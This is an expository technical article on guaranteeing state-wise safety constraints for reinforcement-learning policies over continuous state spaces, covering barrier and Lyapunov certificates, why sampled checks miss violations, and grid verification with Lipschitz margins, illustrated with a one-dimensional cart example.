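# Guaranteeing safety constraints in reinforcement learning over continuous state spaces

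## Writing the safety requirement as a condition on every state

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by trying actions and collecting rewards. Engineers use it for control problems such as driving, balancing and moving a robot arm, where a few real numbers (positions, speeds, angles) describe the situation at any moment. These numbers vary continuously, so nobody can test a finished controller in every situation it may meet. The reward does not rule out dangerous behaviour either. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns more reward by driving fast and so becomes more likely to hit something. Safe reinforcement learning therefore adds explicit constraints. To guarantee a constraint, engineers must first state it precisely, and much of the guarantee's value depends on how they do so.

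### States, actions and the closed-loop map

The *state* x is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, and the *action* u is what the controller does in response. A *policy* π is the rule that picks the action from the state. Training usually produces it as a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a finite list of adjustable parameters θ. The *dynamics* f give the next state, x⁺ = f(x, u). After training the policy no longer changes, so one can substitute u = π(x) into the dynamics. What remains is the *closed-loop map*

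F(x) = f(x, π(x)),

which takes each state to the next one. From a start x₀ the system passes through F(x₀), F(F(x₀)) and so on, and this sequence is its trajectory. Questions about the safety of a finished policy are questions about F. (If chance affects the next state, the conditions below have to bound an expected value instead.)

In the running example, the state is a single number x in [−1, 1], such as a cart's offset in metres from the middle of a two-metre track. The action u shifts the cart, so the next state is x + u, and safety means staying in [−1, 1]. Policy A moves the cart a fifth of the way back to the middle at each step, so u = −0.2x and F(x) = 0.8x. A cart that starts at the edge, x = 1, moves to 0.8, then 0.64, then 0.512.

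### A limit on total cost and a limit at every state

Most work on safe reinforcement learning starts from the constrained Markov decision process. It adds to the states, actions, dynamics and reward a cost function c and a limit d, and it asks for the policy with the highest expected reward subject to

E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(xₜ, uₜ) ] ≤ d,

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of stating a safety constraint and trace the popularity of this one to its form: the constraint has the same structure as the reward, so the same learning machinery handles both. A much stricter entry among the seven requires the cost to stay under a threshold at each step, with probability one. That is a *state-wise constraint*.

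The gap between the two is wide in practice. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports navigation tests with episodes of 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 25. The tasks come from a benchmark suite, *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), which charges an agent for entering a hazardous area and, in its speed-limit tasks, charges exactly 1 for each step above the limit. Suppose that every unsafe step costs 1 and that there is no discounting:

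- A policy that is unsafe at 20 of the 1,000 steps has a total cost of 20. It meets the limit of 25 and breaks the state-wise constraint 20 times.
- A policy that costs nothing in nine episodes out of ten and 200 in the tenth has an expected cost of 20, and it meets the limit too.

The second policy shows the effect of averaging over episodes. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), an evaluation of such methods for autonomous driving, states that a constraint on the expectation over whole trajectories allows some unsafe runs. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) argues for a threshold that holds from each initial state separately.

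One can try to close the gap by lowering the limit. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the probability of ever visiting an unsafe state is at most the expected number of visits. A limit of 25 visits gives no useful bound, since a probability is never above 1, but a limit of 0.01 caps the chance of any violation at 1%. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that at a limit of exactly zero, all costs along the way must be zero, so the cumulative constraint becomes a state-wise one. Even then, it covers only the states that the system reaches from the chosen distribution of starting states. A dangerous state reached with probability zero adds nothing to the expectation, although a system placed there would still fail.

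A cumulative limit suits harms that add up, such as wear or energy use. But a single violation ends the task in a collision, or in Zhao and colleagues' example of a robot that may release a glass only over a stable surface. They also distinguish methods that produce a safe policy once training has converged from methods that keep every intermediate policy safe. A guarantee about F applies to the finished policy and does not limit violations during training.

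### Why an allowed state is not enough

If the safety requirement applies to every state, the safe states must exclude those from which a violation is unavoidable as well as those that already violate the constraint. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with an emergency-braking task. The state consists of the distance d to an obstacle and the speed v, the brakes can slow the car by at most 10 m/s², and the constraint is d ≥ 0, or −d ≤ 0 in the form used here. A car at 20 m/s with 15 m to go satisfies the constraint, and still does a tenth of a second later with about 13 m to go. But stopping from 20 m/s takes v²/20 = 20 m, so even if the brakes are fully on from 15 m away, the car hits the obstacle at 10 m/s, and no policy can prevent the crash. A driver can avoid a crash only from states with d ≥ v²/20, a much smaller set than d ≥ 0.

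The certifier needs an *invariant set*, meaning a set S such that F(x) lies in S for every x in S. If S contains only allowed states and the system starts in S, it never reaches a forbidden one. *D-SafeMPC* (2026) uses this property as its definition of a safe closed-loop system. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) works with the related *control invariant set*, where for each state some available action keeps the system inside. Control invariance means only that some policy could keep the system inside the set, so judging a learned policy requires invariance under F, which means that the learned policy does so. In the braking task, a policy that Yang and colleagues had trained for only 50 steps left the allowed set from a start where staying inside was possible. After 10,000 steps of training, the trajectory they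 plot stayed inside.

### Barrier and Lyapunov inequalities

A *barrier function* h turns membership in S into the sign of a number. It is at most zero exactly on S, and it is positive at every unsafe state. In discrete time, Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, write the condition on it as

h(F(x)) ≤ (1 − η) h(x) for every x in S,

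with a constant η between 0 and 1. (Many papers, *D-SafeMPC* among them, make h positive on the safe side, and then the inequality flips.)

This inequality implies safety for all time from any starting state x in S. Since h(x) ≤ 0 and 1 − η is nonnegative, the right-hand side is at most zero. Hence h(F(x)) ≤ 0, so F(x) is in S. The same argument applies to F(x) and, by induction, to every later state. Because h is positive at all unsafe states, the trajectory never reaches one. Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, give this argument for a slightly more general inequality. The argument uses the inequality at every state the trajectory visits, and nobody knows beforehand which states those will be, so the inequality has to hold at all of S.

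The constant η sets how fast the system may approach the boundary. With η = 0, h may never increase. With η = 1, the condition becomes h(F(x)) ≤ 0, which is the weakest choice and requires only invariance. Working with barrier functions doesn't exclude any safe set, because Strong and colleagues prove that every safe set satisfies an inequality of this kind, provided that the factor on the right may depend on the state. The hard part is finding an h whose set is invariant.

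A function h can easily look like a barrier function without being one. For a cart balancing a pole, Kushwaha and Biron encode the end of the track as h(x) = p² − p_max², where p is the cart's position. This describes the allowed positions correctly, but a cart just short of the end and moving quickly toward it will run off whatever force the motor applies. Yang and colleagues explain that if the action affects h only through a second quantity, here the velocity, a one-step condition on h does not constrain the action. A usable h has to include the velocity, as v²/20 − d does for the braking car.

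That formula assumes continuous braking, but the simulated car of Yang and colleagues moves in steps of 0.1 s and covers each step at the speed it had when the step began. Under full braking, each step reduces d by 0.1v and v by 1, which raises v²/20 − d by 0.05 m. A car exactly on the boundary therefore leaves the set, and from 20 m/s the simulated car needs 21 m to stop, not 20. The error is small, but it invalidates an exact guarantee, and a line of algebra with the one-step inequality is enough to find it. Yang and colleagues say that they chose the rate constant of their barrier condition empirically, without verifying the inequality.

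A *Lyapunov function* V is a certificate for something stronger. It is zero at a target state, which one may place at the origin, and positive everywhere else. Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, state the discrete-time theorem. Let V be continuously differentiable, let the dynamics and the policy be Lipschitz continuous (there is an upper bound on how fast they change per unit of distance), and suppose that

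V(F(x)) < V(x) for every x ≠ 0 with V(x) ≤ c.

Then the set of states with V(x) ≤ c is a *region of attraction*, meaning that a trajectory that starts there stays there and converges to the target. It stays there by the same barrier argument as before. With h(x) = V(x) − c, the decrease condition gives h(F(x)) ≤ h(x), which is the barrier inequality with η = 0. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022) note in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* that in continuous time, too, each Lyapunov function gives a barrier function for every level c.

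Reinforcement learning sometimes provides a candidate for V, because many algorithms already estimate a value function, the total future cost from each state. Without discounting, this function satisfies V(x) = r(x, π(x)) + V(F(x)), where r is the cost of the current step. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that if r is positive everywhere except at the target, V must decrease at each step until the state reaches the target. This holds for the exact value function, but a network that approximates it may violate the inequality, so the inequality still needs to be checked.

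Policy A passes both tests. With h(x) = |x| − 1 and η = 1, the barrier condition becomes 0.8|x| − 1 ≤ 0, which holds on all of [−1, 1]. With V(x) = x², the next value is 0.64x², which is smaller than x² except at zero, so the whole interval is a region of attraction. The Lyapunov condition is stricter than safety, since a policy that kept the cart inside the track but never let it settle would be safe and still fail the condition.

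### Infinitely many constraints on finitely many parameters

Both certificates end in the same form. Collect everything on one side and call it g. For the barrier function,

g(x) = h(F(x)) − (1 − η) h(x), and the requirement is g(x) ≤ 0 for all x in S.

Each state contributes one inequality, so a region of a continuous space contributes infinitely many, while the policy behind F has finitely many parameters. Mathematicians call an optimisation problem with finitely many variables and infinitely many constraints *semi-infinite*. *Exchange Policy Optimization Algorithm for Semi-Infinite Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies a version in which an aircraft must spray enough pesticide on every point of a field. Its constraints limit the expected total cost for each location rather than applying to each state, but there are still infinitely many of them.

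The imbalance already causes trouble in training. A common method gives each constraint a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that rises while the policy violates the constraint. One constraint per state means one multiplier per state, so *SafeRL-Kit* trains a second neural network to output the multiplier for any given state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that existing ways of stabilising a single multiplier are inadequate for such a network. It proposes a training scheme, proves that the scheme converges, and reports better safety and reward than earlier methods. But convergence describes training in the limit, so whether g(x) ≤ 0 holds at every state for the network produced by a finite run still has to be checked.

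Requiring the maximum of g over S to be at most zero combines all the inequalities into one. This mostly restates the problem, since the maximum may lie in a very small part of S. Berkenkamp and colleagues call direct verification over a continuous domain intractable without further restrictive assumptions. Mulagaleti and Del Prete make a similar point about the barrier conditions, and add that the typical approach is to enforce them at sampled states.

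Policy B is built to test that approach. It equals policy A plus a tent-shaped bump b(x) of height 0.5 and half-width 0.04, centred at x = 0.95:

u = −0.2x + b(x), so F(x) = 0.8x + b(x).

The bump is zero outside the interval from 0.91 to 0.99 and rises and falls in straight lines within it. Three ReLU units, the standard building block of neural networks, which output max(0, z) for an input z, represent it exactly:

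b(x) = 12.5 · [max(0, x − 0.91) − 2 max(0, x − 0.95) + max(0, x − 0.99)].

Such a shape is ordinary for a learned policy. A ReLU network is always a continuous piecewise linear function, as Strong and colleagues note, and the tent is one of the simplest of these.

For the running example, take h(x) = |x| − 1 and η = 1, so that g(x) = |F(x)| − 1. Under policy A, g is at most −0.2 everywhere, so the condition holds with a slack of at least 0.2. Policy B gives the same g on 96% of the interval, but at x = 0.95 the next state is 0.76 + 0.5 = 1.26, which is off the track. A check at evenly spaced states can miss this violation. Meeting the condition at one state also does not guarantee safety on later steps. From x = 0.927, the next state is 0.954, so g is negative at 0.927, but the following step takes the cart to 1.21. The smaller set [−0.9, 0.9] is invariant under policy B because the bump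 never acts there, so a certifier could correctly claim safety for that set but not for the whole track.

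## Why a constraint met at sampled states can fail at others

One way to test whether g(x) ≤ 0 on the whole track is to evaluate g at many states and check whether any value is positive. Policy B passes this test on a grid of 21 states from −1 to 1, spaced 0.1 apart. The bump lies strictly between the last two grid states, 0.9 and 1, so the cart moves at every grid state exactly as it would under policy A, and the slack is at least 0.2.

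| State x | On the grid? | Next state F(x) | g(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | yes | 0.64 | −0.36 |
| 0.90 | yes | 0.72 | −0.28 |
| 0.95 | no | 1.26 | +0.26 |
| 1.00 | yes | 0.80 | −0.20 |

The condition fails between the two points where F(x) = 1, one on each side of the tent. On the rising side, 0.8x + 12.5(x − 0.91) = 1 gives x ≈ 0.9305. On the falling side, 0.8x + 12.5(0.99 − x) = 1 gives x ≈ 0.9722. The interval between them is about 0.042 wide, which is 2.1% of a track of length 2.

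Because g is continuous, a violation always fills an interval like this one, so a fine enough grid will find it. Any spacing below 0.0417 is enough here, but calculating that threshold requires knowing the interval's width. Refining the grid step by step without knowing the width is unreliable. A spacing of 0.08 still misses the violation (the nearest grid states, 0.92 and 1, both have slack above 0.13), and a spacing of 0.05 finds it only because 0.95 happens to be a grid state.

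Random sampling does somewhat better. Each uniform sample misses the interval with probability 0.979, so 100 independent samples all miss it with probability 0.979¹⁰⁰, or about 12%. Roughly one certifier in eight would pass policy B after such a test. (A clean run does put a probabilistic limit on the size of the violating share, which a later section derives.)

That share, 2.1% here, is the policy's violation measure. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) estimates it for navigation policies because a policy with a known counterexample may fail only in a small region around it or in many places.

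### Where the gaps come from

The samples miss policy B's violation partly because they are too far apart for how fast F changes. Under policy A, the slope of F is 0.8 everywhere, so F changes by only 0.08 between x = 0.9 and x = 1. On the rising side of policy B's bump, the slope is 13.3, so a slack of 0.27 at x = 0.91 is gone by about x = 0.93. Both functions match the 21 sampled values, so a certifier would need separate information about the slope to determine which one produced them.

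Random samples are more likely to miss a violation when the state has more dimensions. If the state had a second coordinate with the same range, and the violating region were equally narrow in both, the region's share of the state space would drop to 0.044%, and 100 random samples would miss it 96% of the time. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) compares two versions of a training loop that ends when a verifier accepts the certificate. One enumerates the unsafe regions, and the other looks for violations by uniform sampling. On a pendulum, sampling needed 1,934 iterations on average, against 1,563 for enumeration. On a robot arm, sampling produced no verified certificate within 5,000 iterations, while enumeration succeeded after about 2,129.

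Spreading samples evenly also uses much of the effort on regions that need little checking. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025), which computes bounds over small pieces of the state space, needed its smallest pieces where the barrier function or its condition was close to zero and could use larger ones elsewhere. Sampling more densely wherever the sampled slack is small would still miss Policy B's violation, because the slack is large at the samples on either side of it.

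A stronger test with a similar budget starts from each sample and moves it step by step in the direction that increases g. This works well on policy B, where small uphill steps from any start between 0 and 0.99 lead to the top of the bump. But if there is a second, harmless bump at x = 0.5, every search that starts to its left gets stuck there. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) counts a controller as having passed its empirical check when a strong search of this kind finds no violation, and relies on such checks more as the number of dimensions grows. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) uses a looser standard that lets a controller pass with known violations if they make up less than a small share, such as 1%, of the states found by the search.

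Where the samples come from matters as much as how many there are. Engineers often have plenty of states from simulated runs, but these are the states the policy tends to visit. Under policy B, a cart that starts at x = 1 moves to 0.8 and then to 0.64, jumping over the bump. Runs started from each of the 21 grid states never fail, however long they continue. Ten runs of ten states each, from random starts, also give 100 states, but after the first step almost all of them are within 0.8 of the middle. Such a test misses the failure about 78% of the time, compared with 12% for 100 independent samples. The failure can still occur in use if, for example, someone pushes the cart from 0.9 to 0.95, because it then leaves the track on the next step.

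Testing by simulated runs does not require access to the policy's internals. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes methods that treat a learned certificate and policy as a black box and test them on runs that start inside the set the certificate marks as safe. This is better than reusing old training runs because the starting states can cover the whole set. Even so, the number of independent samples from the outer part of the set is closer to the number of runs than to the number of states recorded.

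Averaging during training can hide a small violation. A typical loss takes the mean of max(0, g(x)) over the samples. For policy B, this mean is exactly zero on the 21 grid states. Over the whole track, the violation is a triangle with base 0.042 and height 0.26, so the mean is about 0.0027, a hundredth of the worst violation, and would look like noise in a training log. *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) warns that a network trained on finitely many points may break the barrier conditions somewhere even when the empirical loss falls to zero.

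Some losses also give credit for slack. In *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020), Abate, Ahmed and colleagues count each violation in full and subtract a small multiple of the slack wherever a condition holds, which they find improves learning. For policy B, whose slack averages about 0.6 over the track, a multiple of 0.01 would subtract 0.006 from the loss, more than cancelling the 0.0027 from violations. The total loss would then be negative even though the policy drives the cart off the track. This does no harm in the work of Abate and colleagues because they run a formal check afterwards, but the loss alone can't show that a policy is safe.

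Such a violation can arise by accident, but maximising reward can also favour it. Let J* be the best reward that any policy can earn while satisfying every constraint, and suppose we keep only the constraints at the checked states. Dropping the others can't lower the best attainable reward, as Zhang and colleagues note in one of their proofs. If the best policy for the reduced problem earns more than J*, it must break a dropped constraint, because J* is the most a policy can earn without breaking any. Suppose the cart earned reward for ending each step as far to the right as possible. The best policy under the 21 constraints would then have a spike in each of the 20 gaps.

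For the same reason, the 12% figure applies only to samples drawn after training ends and used once. It does not apply when a policy passes on states it was trained on, or on states that were used to select it.

*Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) measured how often models trained to judge whether an answer to an arithmetic problem is correct still make errors after passing a large fixed check. The experimenters fixed two sets of check examples before training, tested each model on them every 500 steps, and accepted it once it made no errors. For 12-bit numbers, each set held 280,000 examples. Of the 150 models accepted at each bit length, 1 made errors on held-out examples at 8 bits, 10 did at 10 bits, and 44 did at 12 bits. No two of the ten faulty 10-bit models erred on the same held-out example, so adding any one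 held-out example to the check would have caught at most one of them. The task is discrete and has no distance between neighbouring states to exploit, so it is only a parallel to the control problem.

A missed state also affects the states that lead to it, because the induction behind an invariant set fails for every trajectory that passes through it. Under policy B, the states that fail immediately make up 2.1% of the track, but those from which the cart eventually leaves make up 2.5%, because they include states such as 0.927, which lead into the violating interval. At 1.26, the cart is also outside the checked region. The formula for F happens to bring it back after two more steps, but a trained network could output anything there, and a real cart would already have fallen off the end of the track.

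### Constraint grids with up to 10,000 points

Zhang and colleagues tested how well a fixed grid works in reinforcement learning. Their two tasks, including the crop spraying mentioned earlier, set a cumulative limit for each location rather than a condition on each state. Both kinds of problem have the same structure, because there is a continuum of constraints and training enforces only a finite number of them.

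In the first task, a ship crosses a unit square between opposite corners, with an ecological reserve in the middle. The ship's pollution at each location falls off exponentially with distance, and each location has its own limit, strictest at the reserve. The baseline imposes these limits on a grid of 5×5, 10×10 or 50×50 locations and trains with CRPO, an algorithm that alternates between raising the reward and reducing constraint violations. The second task is the crop spraying, over a field of 20 by 2 units where the need is greatest around three planting centres. The grids for this task have 10×10, 50×50 and 100×100 points.

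In both tasks, violations shrank as the grid became finer but remained at the finest grid, which had 10,000 constraints in the field task. In the ship task, where the paper discusses the trade-off, finer grids also reduced reward, as expected if the policies trained on coarse grids had gained reward by violating the constraint between grid points.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to the unsampled locations. This is plausible for the ship. If the grid includes the edges of the square, a location can receive up to 14 times as much pollution as the nearest grid point on the 5×5 grid, and up to 24% more on the 50×50 grid. The explanation is less clear for the field, because on the 100×100 grid the required dose at a location can exceed the value interpolated from the surrounding grid points by only about 0.06, compared with a peak requirement of 2.8. A much larger violation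 would suggest that training had failed to meet some of the 10,000 constraints it was given. Violations at the grid points themselves would show whether this happened, but the paper does not report them. A later section covers the paper's own method, an exchange algorithm that adds constraints where it finds violations.

### Violations that verifiers found

Abate and colleagues recorded a clear case of a certificate that passed at every sampled state but failed elsewhere. They wanted a Lyapunov function for a system with two state variables, over a disc of radius 100. They trained a small network until it met the Lyapunov conditions at every state in a random sample. They then used an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values of the variables can satisfy a logical formula, to look for a state in the disc where a condition failed. The solver found one, so they added it to the sample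 and retrained. The new network met the conditions at every state in the enlarged sample, but the solver found another state where it failed. The solver found no such state for the third network, which amounts to a proof that the network meets the conditions throughout the disc.

*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) stops training when the network's errors are below a threshold at a number of random points. It then uses a solver to check the entire domain, because the errors can be below the threshold at those points and above it elsewhere. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) shows a candidate barrier certificate, trained on sampled states, whose boundary cuts through both the set of starting states and the unsafe set.

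*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how common such failures are. It introduces a test that can prove a ReLU barrier function right or wrong, and applies it to 24 trained networks for systems with two to six state variables. Seven of the networks were wrong, in each case because the set the network described was not invariant. The paper does not say that the networks had first passed a sampling test, so this is a failure rate for trained certificates in general, and the rate among those that pass a careful sampling test could well be lower.

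Most of the failures were among the larger networks for each system. In the two-dimensional system, a network with 32 hidden units passed and one with 128 failed. The boundary of the supposedly safe set crosses 48 linear pieces for the smaller network and 188 for the larger one. More pieces leave more places where a bump like policy B's could occur, though seven failures are too few to establish a trend.

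## Checking a grid of states with a Lipschitz margin

Policies A and B agree at all 21 grid states and differ only in how steeply F rises and falls between those states. If a certifier has an upper bound on that steepness, checking finitely many states is enough. The bound limits how much g can rise between a checked state and an unchecked one, so the certifier requires that much slack at every checked state.

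### The lemma

Suppose that for some number L,

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L ‖x − y‖ for all x and y in S,

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the two states. The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant of g on S, and any larger number also works in what follows. Let τ be the cover radius of the checked states, meaning the largest distance from any state in S to its nearest checked state. Then:

If g(xᵢ) ≤ −Lτ at every checked state xᵢ, then g(x) ≤ 0 at every x in S.

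To prove this, take any x in S and let xᵢ be the nearest checked state. The distance between them is at most τ, so g(x) ≤ g(xᵢ) + L‖x − xᵢ‖ ≤ −Lτ + Lτ = 0. The proof doesn't need g to be smooth, so g can be a ReLU network. The checked states can also be irregularly spaced, as long as their cover radius is known.

The 21 grid states are 0.1 apart, so τ = 0.05. Under policy A, g(x) = 0.8|x| − 1 has Lipschitz constant 0.8, and the required margin is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. The smallest slack on the grid is 0.2, at the two ends of the track, so the lemma certifies policy A for the whole track. Under policy B, L is 13.3 and the required margin is 0.665. Only the nine states from −0.4 to 0.4 have that much slack, so policy B fails the check.

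The check can refuse a safe policy. Let policy C be policy B with the bump turned upside down, so that F(x) = 0.8x − b(x). The bump now pushes the cart toward the middle (from 0.95 it moves to 0.26), and the cart never leaves the track. But policy C has the same 21 values and the same L as policy B, so the check refuses it too. A finer grid can tell the two policies apart. 67 evenly spaced states are enough for a cover radius of τ = 0.015, which brings the margin just below 0.2. Policy B fails at one of these states, about 0.955, from which it sends the cart to 1.20. Policy C has enough slack at all 67, so it passes.

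### Refining the grid

The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the region S. Policy B fails on the full track, but on [−0.9, 0.9] its bump never acts, so L is 0.8 and the slack is at least 0.18. The grid with τ = 0.05 certifies that smaller set.
2. Find an upper bound L on the Lipschitz constant of g over S.
3. Choose τ and place the states.
4. Evaluate g at each state. If any value is positive, that state is a counterexample and the policy fails.
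5. If every state has slack of at least Lτ, the condition holds on all of S. Otherwise, add states around those with too little slack, and check again.

In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) use a loop of this kind to verify neural network policies in systems with random disturbances. Their verifier refines the grid only around states where a smaller margin could change the result, which avoids unnecessary refinement around definite violations.

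The loop ends unless the worst value of g is exactly zero. If the worst value is −m, with m positive, the check passes once τ ≤ m/L. If the worst value is v > 0, the checked state nearest to the worst state has g at least v − Lτ, so any grid with τ below v/L contains a counterexample. For policy B, v/L is 0.26/13.3, or about 0.0195. Computing this threshold requires the height and steepness of the violation but not its width.

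A Lyapunov condition always has a worst value of zero, because V stops decreasing at the target. Under policy A with V(x) = x², the decrease at x is 0.36x², and its slope on the track is at most 0.72. At τ = 0.05 the margin is 0.036, so a checked state can pass only if |x| is at least 0.316. Making the uncertified zone closer to the target ten times smaller would require a τ one hundred times smaller. Verifiers therefore exclude a small ball around the target from the check. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) excludes a ball of radius 0.1 when checking that V is positive for a pendulum. The certificate then shows that the system reaches the neighbourhood of the target, but its behaviour inside that neighbourhood needs a separate argument.

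### How the grid grows with dimension

In several dimensions, the simplest grid divides a box into small cubes and checks the centre of each. The corners of a cube are the points farthest from its centre. With n state variables and cubes of side d, they lie d√n/2 away, so a cover radius of τ requires d = 2τ/√n. Mulagaleti and Del Prete give the resulting count as

N = ∏ₖ ⌈wₖ/d⌉,

where wₖ is the width of the box along axis k and the brackets mean rounding up. For a box of side 2 and τ = 0.05, this gives:

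| State variables | Side d | States per axis | Total states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.071 | 29 | 841 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 40 | 2,560,000 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 49 | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| 8 | 0.035 | 57 | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |

(The running example has 21 states rather than 20 because its grid includes both ends of the track.)

At a million evaluations per second, checking six variables takes just under four hours and checking eight takes three and a half years. Halving τ multiplies the number of evaluations by about 2ⁿ, so the six-variable check would then take ten days. If a certifier's bound on L is twice the true constant, τ must be halved to keep the same margin, which makes the six-variable check take about 64 times as long.

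The Lipschitz constant L and the cover radius τ must use the same measure of distance, or the margin will be wrong by a factor that grows with the number of variables, n. Badings and colleagues add up the absolute differences along the axes, so a cube whose corners lie within τ of its center has a half-width of at most τ/n.

### Wider spacing where there is more slack

A uniform grid has to be fine enough for the state with the least slack, so it checks more states than necessary elsewhere. A checked state with slack s certifies every state within s/L of it. For policy C, where L = 13.3, this radius is 0.075 at the middle of the track and only 0.015 at the edge. Spacing the states so that each one's interval just meets the next covers the track with 27 states instead of 67.

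With a valid L, denser sampling where the slack is small no longer misses policy B's violation. The slack of 0.28 at x = 0.9 certifies states only up to 0.921, and the slack of 0.2 at x = 1 certifies states only down to 0.985. The violation lies in the uncertified interval between them.

Mulagaleti and Del Prete work out in advance how far apart the samples may be, using the barrier function h itself. They start with a barrier inequality that holds at each sample x̄ with a fixed slack δ,

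h(F(x̄)) ≤ (1 − η) h(x̄) − δ,

and want a weaker inequality at every state of the safe set S, namely h(F(x)) ≤ (1 − η′) h(x), with η′ between η and 1. Since h is negative inside S, raising η to η′ makes the right-hand side larger by (η′ − η)|h(x)|. This extra room is zero on the boundary and grows toward the interior.

To use it, they cut S into layers according to the value of h. In the layer whose outermost level is γ ≤ 0, every state has h ≤ γ. Let x be any state in that layer and x̄ a sample in the same layer at a distance of at most ε. If L_h and L_F bound the Lipschitz constants of h and F, then h(F(x)) exceeds h(F(x̄)) by at most L_h L_F ε, and h(x) is at least h(x̄) − L_h ε. Hence

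h(F(x)) − (1 − η′) h(x)
≤ [h(F(x̄)) − (1 − η) h(x̄)] + (η′ − η) h(x̄) + L_h (L_F + 1 − η′) ε
≤ −δ − (η′ − η)|γ| + L_h (L_F + 1 − η′) ε.

The last line is at most zero if

ε ≤ (δ + (η′ − η)|γ|) / (L_h (L_F + 1 − η′)).

When η′ = η, the second term in the numerator disappears and the formula reduces to the lemma, with one spacing for all of S. Setting η′ = 1 requires only invariance and needs the fewest samples.

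Their test system has two state variables. The state must stay outside a disc of radius 0.4 and inside one of radius 2.8, so the safe set is a ring. They use δ = 0.01, η = 0.2, L_h = 1.6854 and L_F = 1.4325. For η′ = 0.4, the formula allows a distance of only 0.0034 near the boundary but about 0.042 in the deepest layer, where h is at most −0.66. A sample in the deepest layer therefore covers about 150 times as much area as one near the boundary.

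| Certified rate η′ | Samples at one spacing | Layers | Samples with layers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2,788,210 | 32 | 273,676 | 15.1 s |
| 0.6 | 2,294,426 | 20 | 139,697 | 9.7 s |
| 0.8 | 2,064,837 | 11 | 111,581 | 5.7 s |

Layering cuts the number of samples by a factor of 10 to 18. The running time shows less of the benefit, since the program draws points from a larger set and throws away those outside the current layer, so more layers mean more discarded points. The certified set is also very slightly smaller than the ring where h ≤ 0. For η′ = 0.4 it is the part where h ≤ −0.0086, which the paper proves is invariant. (The paper also has a version for random samples, which belongs with the probabilistic guarantees in a later section.)

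The saving depends on the shape of the set. In higher dimensions, most of a set's volume lies close to its boundary, where the samples have to be dense, so layering should help less. Even with layering, the grid still grows exponentially with dimension.

### Why sampled slopes give only a lower bound

If the Lipschitz constant L is set too low, the check can certify an unsafe policy, however tight the spacing formula is. Setting L too high makes the grid finer than necessary.

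The obvious way to estimate L is to evaluate the function at many pairs of states and take the largest slope. For F, this gives

max over sampled pairs of ‖F(x) − F(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖.

L is at least as large as each of these slopes, so the estimate is a lower bound, but the lemma requires an upper bound. On the 21 grid states, the steepest slope under policy B is 0.8. With L = 0.8 the margin is 0.04, and the check certifies policy B even though it drives the cart off the track. Random pairs are little better. The rising side of the bump takes up 2% of the track, so both states of a random pair fall there once in 2,500 tries, and a sample of 100 pairs includes the full slope of 13.3 about 4% of the time.

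Mulagaleti and Del Prete suggest this estimate for the dynamics and write it as a lower bound. They note that one could instead combine the Lipschitz constants of the controller and the dynamics, but they treat estimating the constants as outside the paper's scope. The guarantee in their example therefore depends on the estimate of 1.4325 for L_F. If the true constant were 20% larger, the allowed distance at η′ = 0.4 would shrink by about 12%, and samples placed at the original distance would no longer give a guarantee.

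Statistics does not close this gap without further assumptions. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) points out that an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant cannot be estimated without sampling every point, because the constant is a supremum over the whole space. The data do support a lower confidence bound, which one can raise until it probably exceeds the true constant. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) shows that estimating the constant gets harder as the dimension grows, whatever the function.

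A more elaborate method, CLEVER, takes the largest gradient from each of many batches of samples, fits an extreme-value distribution to these maxima and extrapolates to the distribution's endpoint. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) finds that such estimates are often tight and scale well but give no formal certificate. Computing exact gradients at sampled states has the same weakness, because it doesn't bound the gradient at other states.

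Sampled slopes are still useful for testing a claimed bound L. A single slope above L refutes the bound, and if the largest slope found is far below L, a tighter bound may be worth looking for.

### Composing the constants of the parts

A valid upper bound has to come from the structure of the system. The simplest approach multiplies the constants of its parts. If f has constant L_f, the policy has constant L_π and the certificate V has constant L_V, Badings and colleagues use

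K = L_V L_f (L_π + 1)

for the function V(F(x)). A change in the state affects the next state in two ways, directly and through the action, and the factor L_π + 1 adds the two effects.

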